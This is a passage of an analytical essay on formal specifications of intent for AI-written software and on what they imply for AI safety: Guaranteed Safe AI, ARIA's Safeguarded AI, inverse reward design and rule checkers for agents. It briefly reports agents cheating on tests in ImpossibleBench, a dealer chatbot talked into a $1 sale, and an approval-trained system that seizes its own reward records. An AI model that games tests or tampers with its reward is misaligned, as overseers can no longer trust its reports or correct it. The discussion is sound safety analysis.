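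The parts that can be formalized become a specification in Verus. In GitHub Next's example, a team decides that "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", where a token is what lets a logged-in user act. A simple version in Verus could be:

```rust
ensures token.is_admin ==> account.is_admin
```

A verifier can check this for every account. But a program that never issues an admin token would also pass, and the line doesn't cover an administrator who loses the role while still holding a token. The agent might bring up either point by asking a good question before anyone approves the document.

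PDD Kit then tries to prove that the agent's code meets the specification. If the specification contradicts itself, the team decides how to resolve the contradiction. PDD Kit uses tests to check anything that has to be taken on trust, such as an outside cryptography library. A language model also looks for gaps. Each result is labelled as proved or tested, which helps reviewers avoid confusing the two.

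PDD Kit is close to what Lahiri proposed, but it is a prototype with almost no published evidence. GitHub Next's chart of how it moves human time from reviewing code to reviewing intent is labelled "illustrative, not measured". Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), an AI-written summary of Microsoft Research's announcement, mentions one trial, in which the team verified the login logic of a demonstration pet shop and found existing bugs. The developer reviewed only the intent. The summary doesn't give the number of bugs or the time spent.

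### The case for the programme

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the economic case. Suppose that writing and checking a specification costs S, proving the code costs P, and the bugs this prevents would have cost B. Verification is worthwhile if

S + P < B

Proving the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. At that rate, P alone exceeds B for most software. If AI brings P close to zero, the decision depends on S, which intent formalization tries to reduce.

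Kleppmann accepts that the challenge then moves to the specification, but calls this progress because a specification is vastly easier to write than a proof. It is progress for people who would otherwise have written the proof by hand. Most developers have never written one, so for them the specification is extra work, and the relevant comparison is with the testing and review they already do. Kleppmann also thinks the risk of AI losing subtleties when translating between English and formal language is manageable. The newest models' low error rates on textbook mathematics support this, though textbooks are much clearer than most requests for software.

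De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that specifications are easier to write than optimized code. AI has removed the friction of writing code by hand, which used to force people to design carefully, and he argues that having to say precisely what "correct" means would restore some of it.

De Moura also claims that proof exposes wrong assumptions that tests and code share, because the proof fails where an assumption doesn't hold. This fails if the specification contains the same assumption, as happened when one model misread "remove duplicates" in both the code and the postcondition.

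A more convincing argument concerns software that affects many people. Somebody has to decide what "correct" means for a voting system or a medical device, and de Moura acknowledges that formal methods can't make that choice. But a public specification lets outsiders see what the designers chose, which is much harder to work out from the code alone.

The Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists set research priorities, backed similar ideas in August 2026. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of its workshop, calls natural language a lossy medium because details disappear when people put a wish into words and again when a model turns the words into code, with no record of what was lost. The report recommends building models that ask users about unstated assumptions, formalizing the answers enough to check them, and continually comparing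 the specification with the code and tests. It also calls for models that produce proofs along with code.

The workshop report is useful for showing what experts think is worth funding, but it contains no new measurements. Several participants work on formal methods, so their support isn't surprising. Burns and colleagues also describe current models as passive text generators that don't surface assumptions, which understates the abilities of agents that already ask questions.

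### Better models and plain questions

Those questions might be enough without anything formal. If a user asks for duplicates to be removed, a good agent could reply, "Should I keep one copy of a number that appears twice, or remove both?" The answer settles the matter, and the user never sees a postcondition. As models improve, they should get better at choosing when to ask and when to assume. The user can then try the program and correct whatever is still wrong.

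The TiCoder study compared TiCoder with the usual way of working, in which an assistant simply offers code. The improvement from 40% to 84% may therefore come mostly from asking the user about the right case, and a question in plain English might have worked as well.

Predictions about what models will need from people have also proved wrong. *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025) recalls a senior engineer predicting in 2022 that engineers would mostly write tests and specifications. The blogger agreed at the time, expecting agents to need both to reach correct code by trial and error. Instead, writing tests was one of the first jobs the blogger felt comfortable handing to AI. The blogger still has hope for formal methods in large systems, but warns that reviewing an AI-written specification is useless for people who don't know enough to find holes in it.

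In evakhoury's Hacker News thread *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025), programmers raised similar objections to Kleppmann's article. One listed everyday problems that proof doesn't address, such as confusing interfaces and customers who aren't clear about what they want. Another pointed out that fewer people can read a formal specification than can write the code.

In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends giving agents fast checks they can run themselves and having people review the evidence instead of every line. These checks include property-based tests and random comparisons between an old version and its replacement. Lahiri would count them as specifications, so part of the disagreement is about terminology. The rest is about whether users should spend time approving something formal, or leave the checks to the agent and judge the program.

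A formal check has one clear advantage over an answer in a chat because it will still run if another agent rewrites the function in six months, while that agent may never see the conversation. But the original agent could have turned the answer into a test without showing the test to the user, saving the user's time at the risk of a bad translation. PDD Kit takes a similar risk when it asks people to approve plain-language intent and leaves Verus to the machine.

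*FlowCheck* (Wu, 2026) directly compares a formal check with a capable model. FlowCheck is for people who build web apps with AI and don't read the code. They state how information should move through the interface, for example that a phone number typed into a form should appear on the confirmation page. FlowCheck turns each constraint into a query that an analysis tool runs on the code.

Wu inserted 30 constraint violations into four apps that Claude Code had written. FlowCheck flagged all 30 with no false alarms. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.7, were significantly less accurate when asked to find bugs in the same code. The comparison gave FlowCheck an advantage, since Wu chose faults that broke the constraints it was checking. It also doesn't measure how often users would think of the right constraint. But it does show that users can state machine-checkable constraints without learning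 a formal language.

### What would count as success

Lahiri measures the value of a specification by the bugs it prevents, and wants tools to get as many correct specifications as possible from each question. Counting questions is too generous to methods that ask hard ones, because approving [2,3] as the shared elements of two short lists takes a few seconds, while checking a condition with two quantifiers might take ten minutes. A better measure is how many intent errors a method prevents per hour of the user's attention, and the programme succeeds if it does better on this than its rivals for real changes to real systems.

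Researchers could test this by randomly assigning change requests from working projects to three methods. In the first, a strong agent writes the code, and the user tries it and reports any problems. In the second, the same agent also asks questions in plain language. In the third, it also produces a formal specification for the user to approve. Each user would get the same total time, and the researchers would count how often the finished change turned out not to be what the user wanted.

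Suppose, as an invented example, that the three methods left 12, 7 and 6 errors in 40 changes. A study that compared only the first and third would appear to show that formal specifications prevented six errors, although questions alone could have prevented five of them. The TiCoder study has this weakness.

The trial would have to run for months, because much of the benefit of a specification may come when somebody later changes the code. The time people spend keeping the specification up to date should count against it. Serious errors should count for more than trivial ones, since preventing one leak of customer data may be worth more than preventing ten misplaced buttons.

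*A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) comes closest to giving a figure for user attention. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, had an agent build a lock client, a component that stops two computers from doing the same job at once. It took about three hours of Brooker's time and a day of the agent's. Brooker didn't read any of the implementation but expects it to have fewer bugs for its size than anything else from a 30-year career.

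Some of those hours went into deciding what the lock should promise. An ordinary lock of this kind is safe only if the program acts soon after checking that it still holds the lock. Brooker therefore added a second way to write data, in which the database rejects the write if the program has lost the lock. This method doesn't depend on clocks. A user with less expertise than Brooker might not have known to ask for it. Brooker had no comparison group, and wouldn't apply the same standard to most business software.

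The programme would fail if users approved wrong specifications as readily as they approve wrong code, or if checking specifications took longer than fixing the errors they prevent. If it worked better than asking users plain questions only for parsers, locks and encryption, it would still be valuable, because much other software depends on these. But it would not be a general answer to the intent gap, since most people who ask an agent for a program want other kinds of software.

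## What this implies for giving goals to more capable AI

People also give agents goals other than writing programs. Suppose a company asks an agent to find it a new office and negotiate the lease. This request leaves out at least as much as "remove duplicates" does, and misreading it could do far more harm.

### What software has that a lease lacks

A programmer can easily run a new function thousands of times before anyone depends on it, whereas the agent negotiates this lease only once. It could practise on simulated landlords, but that would help only to the extent that they behave like real ones.

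The function also only takes a list and returns a list, so a short postcondition can cover everything it's supposed to do. But the agent sends emails, and their effects depend on the people who read them. A landlord might take offence, or a competitor might learn about the move.

A developer can usually restore the old version of a function that turns out to be wrong, but a company can't easily undo a ten-year lease. The lease is also harder to check, because nobody can tell from the signed document whether the landlord would have accepted 10% less.

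These are differences of degree. Payment software can make irreversible mistakes too, and the company can make the agent's task more like the software's. It could cap the rent, approve each email and let only a person sign. These limits narrow the interface and keep mistakes reversible for longer, but they take up people's time.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend verification to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their proposal has three parts:

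- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

The verifier may prove that harm is impossible or only that its probability is below some bound. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before it takes effect.

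In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model is K, and the safety specification is R because it describes the world and not just the program. The guarantee is useless if K is false or R isn't what people want.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that can be satisfied completely. "Keep the risk of injury below one in a million" qualifies, but "Make as much money as possible" doesn't, because there is always more to make. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete goals doesn't apply to specifications that meet this requirement, just as it doesn't apply to pass-or-fail specifications for software.

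The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε at 0.1%, this is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so long plans need an extremely accurate model or frequent fresh checks.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as AI systems work in more open-ended settings. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world. A specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. That's a fair point, but an error in that statement is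 more serious for an approach that promises a guarantee.

They also suggest easier targets, such as DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in approved locations.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson thinks even these targets are out of reach for now. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked its onboard software for internal errors but had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of it in place.

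Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would be harder still. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such proposals need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

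Nora Ammann, one of the paper's contributors, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. To guarantee that a virus won't infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins might help it enter a human cell, and reject every sequence unless the answer is clearly no. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a whole body. Martinez Suñe adds that the proposal doesn't require a 0% failure rate, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm.

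Ammann is right that a cautious rule can be much easier to check than an exact prediction. But the rule covers only what is written into it. A virus that destroys wheat would pass a test about human cells, and so might a gene for a toxin. Such a rule could still prevent many disasters, though it's much narrower than "make nothing harmful".

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. For errors in the world model, she suggests a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simpler backup controller if they differ. The monitor is useful even with a guarantee, because it checks the assumptions the guarantee depends on. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* missed this, calling monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for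 anyone who really had a guarantee. However, this approach needs a safe state to fall back to, and a half-finished negotiation may not have one.

Manipulation is a harder problem. Ammann says the approach is meant partly for AI that is unsafe to talk to because it could exploit human psychology. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving safety for a whole set of possible human behaviours. But if the set includes everything a manipulated person might do, few safety guarantees may hold for all of it.

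Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't seem promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do, so by her account it wouldn't help much with the lease. It also doesn't aim to give an AI the right intentions. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, where it might, for example, keep a grid stable.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

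The British government's research agency ARIA set out to test these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA planned to let AI do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that would pass on only verified outputs. It hoped that a successful demonstration would build support for deploying powerful AI only in this way.

The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency had cancelled a project to develop specialised machine learning, because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the project's £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis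 that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use equally capable AI without one.

Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA is inviting teams to work in eight-week cycles, building security-critical software with machine-checked proofs while another team tries to break each system.

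This moves the programme closer to the problems that best suit formal specifications, which have narrow interfaces and clearly described attackers. One commenter who doubted most of the original proposal also thought the software security part was worth keeping. But the change doesn't show that a gatekeeper for a power grid would fail, because ARIA made it before running the larger projects that would have tested one.

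Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that help people write and question specifications, a step Lahiri also considers the bottleneck. It also funds research on how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks. The customers of a power grid, for example, may disagree about who should lose power first, whereas someone who asks for duplicates to be removed can decide alone what that means.

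### Goals as incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied contracts that can't cover everything. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI's stated goal with an employment contract. In their example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, because the worker knows that the employer would object, and law and custom treat avoiding such damage as part of the job. The robot is guided only by its reward, which gives it no reason to avoid the vase.

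Strong incentives can backfire when a contract is incomplete. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Teachers who are paid for test scores may spend less time on anything the tests leave out, so a school might do better to pay them a fixed salary. This is another reason not to have an agent pursue an incomplete goal as hard as it can.

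Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly propose building AI that can fill the gaps as people do, by working out what a community would take for granted. Language models have learned much of this from text, and nearly all of them would advise against knocking over the vase. But a model can know a norm and still not follow it. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents cheated on tests even when instructed to stop and report a flawed one. Human workers have further reasons to follow norms, because they have reputations to protect and can end up in court.

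### A stated goal as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats a stated goal as evidence of what its author wants. The agent infers which true goals would have led the author to write that goal, given the situations they had in mind.

Suppose an agent's job is to free disk space, and it considers two possible goals. Under goal A, every deleted gigabyte is worth 1 point. Goal B is the same, except that every deleted gigabyte of photos is worth −20 points. The agent starts out 90% confident that A is the right goal.

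The user can write either "delete everything" or "delete everything except photos", after trying the instruction on a test computer. The method assumes that people tend to choose instructions that work well in the test. If V is the number of points an instruction would earn there under the true goal, then

P(instruction | goal) ∝ e^V

The user writes "delete everything". What the agent should conclude depends on what was on the test computer.

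| Test computer held | P(instruction given A) | P(instruction given B) | P(B) afterwards | Expected points for deleting 1 GB of photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB of temporary files | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | −1.1 |
| 1 GB of temporary files, 1 GB of photos | 0.73 | 0.000000002 | almost 0% | almost 1 |

In the first row, both instructions would have had the same effect in the test, so the user's choice gives no evidence about photos. The agent's confidence stays at 90%, and deleting a gigabyte of photos has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. The agent should therefore leave the photos alone, even though the instruction was to delete everything.

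In the second row, the instruction would have deleted photos during the test. Under goal B that would have scored 1 − 20 = −19, compared with 1 for the other instruction. A user with that goal would almost certainly have written something else, so the agent can go ahead.

Asking may be better than either. In the first case, the agent can ask, then delete the photos if the goal is A and keep them if it is B, which is worth 0.9 points per gigabyte on average. The agent should ask if the interruption loses the user fewer points than that.

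The researchers tested the method on simple simulated maps. The designer had written a reward without considering lava, but the robot still learned to avoid lava when it later came across some. However, the method depends on assumptions that someone has to supply. The agent would have deleted the photos in the first case too if it had initially assigned goal B a probability below about 5%. It would also have deleted them if it had never considered that photos might matter, or if the user had tested it on a computer with photos and failed to notice that they were gone.

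### Formal limits on what an agent may do

Companies already use a simpler approach, which leaves the goal informal and formally restricts the agent's actions. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) starts from a car dealer's chatbot that someone talked into agreeing to sell a car for $1. In Meijer's proposed system, the agent writes a plan as a small logical program instead of acting directly, and a solver checks the plan against the dealer's rules.

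The plan amounts to a table of the deals it would make, each with a customer, a model and a price. The rules define a second table, of the deals the dealer allows. The solver looks for a deal in the first table that is not in the second. It finds a sale for $1, so the plan is rejected and the agent has to write another.

Meijer calls the system watertight because an independent checker makes it unnecessary to trust the agent's proofs. But the checker is only as good as the rules it checks against. A model also translates the user's request into logic, and Meijer gives no figures for how often the translation is correct.

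In December 2025 Amazon announced a service that translates English rules for agents into Cedar, its language for access rules, and checks each of an agent's requests against them. Suppose a shop writes "Don't refund a customer more than $500." In Cedar, this could become:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 };
```

An agent can't get around this rule by arguing. But it could still make ten $400 refunds to the same customer, because the translation limits each refund, and the shop may have meant to limit the total. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so enforcing a limit on the total also requires the shop's software to supply a running total.

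Few studies have measured how accurate such translations are. In *AgentSpec* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's model o1 write safety rules for simulated household robots. About 96% of what the rules flagged as dangerous was dangerous, but they caught only about 71% of the dangers. Newer models would probably do better. Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reported in 2025 that their system for checking statements against company policies exceeded 99% soundness, meaning that it almost never approved an invalid statement. For the most important checks, it translates a statement several times and compares the results. However, a system with high soundness can still reject many valid statements, and repeated translations can contain the same mistake.

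### Written behaviour specifications

AI companies describe the broader behaviour they want from their models in long English documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The companies use these documents in training and evaluation, but no verifier can check a model against them.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues looked for ambiguities and contradictions in such documents. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as being helpful to a business and treating people fairly, and gave them to 12 models. The models' responses differed significantly on more than 70,000 of the requests.

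Strong disagreement between models was often a sign of a problem in the Model Spec's text. When five OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five violated the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often as usual. Some principles conflicted directly. For example, models should assume good intentions under the Model Spec, but also refuse some help that could be dangerous, and a request can fall under both principles. The three models that judged compliance agreed with one another only moderately. The researchers deliberately chose difficult requests, so the results don't show how often ordinary users run into these problems.

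In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He, Peter Henderson and colleagues used ideas from law to make models interpret written principles more consistently. They had a panel of models apply the principles to 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations. The models' judgements became more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous principles or told the models which method of interpretation to use. But models can agree with each other and still be wrong about what the author of a principle meant, especially if the models are similar.

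Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 mostly accepts that it will be incomplete. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but otherwise explains the company's reasons and relies on Claude's judgement. Where the text needs interpreting, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent. This is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend, but it also makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict from the text, a complaint Ammann makes about constitutions in general. A formal limit on refunds is much easier to audit, but nobody could write enough of these limits to cover every conversation.

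### If intent formalization succeeds for software

If the trials show that users who approve formal specifications get fewer unwanted programs than users who spend the same amount of attention just answering questions, that would be encouraging for attempts to limit what AI can do. A rule about refunds or file access is a small specification over a narrow interface, so the tools that help someone notice a missing condition in a sorting function should also help a shop notice that its refund limit can be read two ways. Better specifications would also make it easier to verify the software that confines an agent, such as firewalls and permission systems.

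Limits on single actions can still miss harm that builds up over many of them, as with the ten refunds. Someone has to think of limiting the total, and for a capable agent with many tools there may be far too many harmful combinations of actions to list.

Success with software would be much weaker evidence that formal specifications can capture an AI's goals. An agent can obey every prohibition by doing nothing, so prohibitions don't describe what the user wants done. A company could require its agent to rent a central office for no more than £30,000 a month, and the agent could meet both conditions with a building the staff hate. The usual way to find such gaps is to show the user examples, but this works badly when the user can't judge them or sees the first real one only after the agent has signed a lease.

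A correct specification also doesn't ensure that a model will adopt it as a goal. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system trained on human approval may learn to take control of whatever records the approval instead of doing what people want. Verifiers can prove that a sorting function meets its specification, but nobody can prove that a large language model will pursue a particular goal in every situation.

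### If it fails even for software

If users can't produce good specifications for ordinary programs, plans that need broad specifications of acceptable behaviour become much less plausible. The most ambitious versions of guaranteed safe AI would be affected most, because they would have to define harm in general. Safeguarded AI's aim of having a small human team audit the specifications behind the work of many agents would also be less plausible. Rules that a company translates from English without expert review would deserve less trust.

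How much the failure of formal specifications matters depends on its cause. One possible cause is that trying a program and fixing what's wrong works better. This approach depends on programs being easy to run and change, so its advantage wouldn't carry over to actions that can't be undone. A formal spending limit could be worth an hour of someone's time even if a formal specification of a web page isn't. Another possible cause is high cost, which would be less of an obstacle where mistakes are serious enough to justify paying experts, as with the seL4 kernel.

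It would be more worrying if users approved wrong specifications because they couldn't see what was missing. The same weakness would probably affect people who review an agent's plans in plain English, so it would also count against safety approaches that rely on human approval. Inverse reward design would still work in principle, since it treats stated goals as incomplete, but asking users would help less if they often gave wrong answers.

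Other safeguards depend much less on anyone's ability to specify intent. A company can withhold credentials from an agent, run it without internet access, keep backups and delay large payments. Verifiers can prove properties that nearly everyone wants, such as the absence of crashes. Researchers can check a model's internal workings for signs of deception without a complete account of what its user wants. None of these safeguards would make the agent choose the right office, but they would limit the damage if it chose badly.
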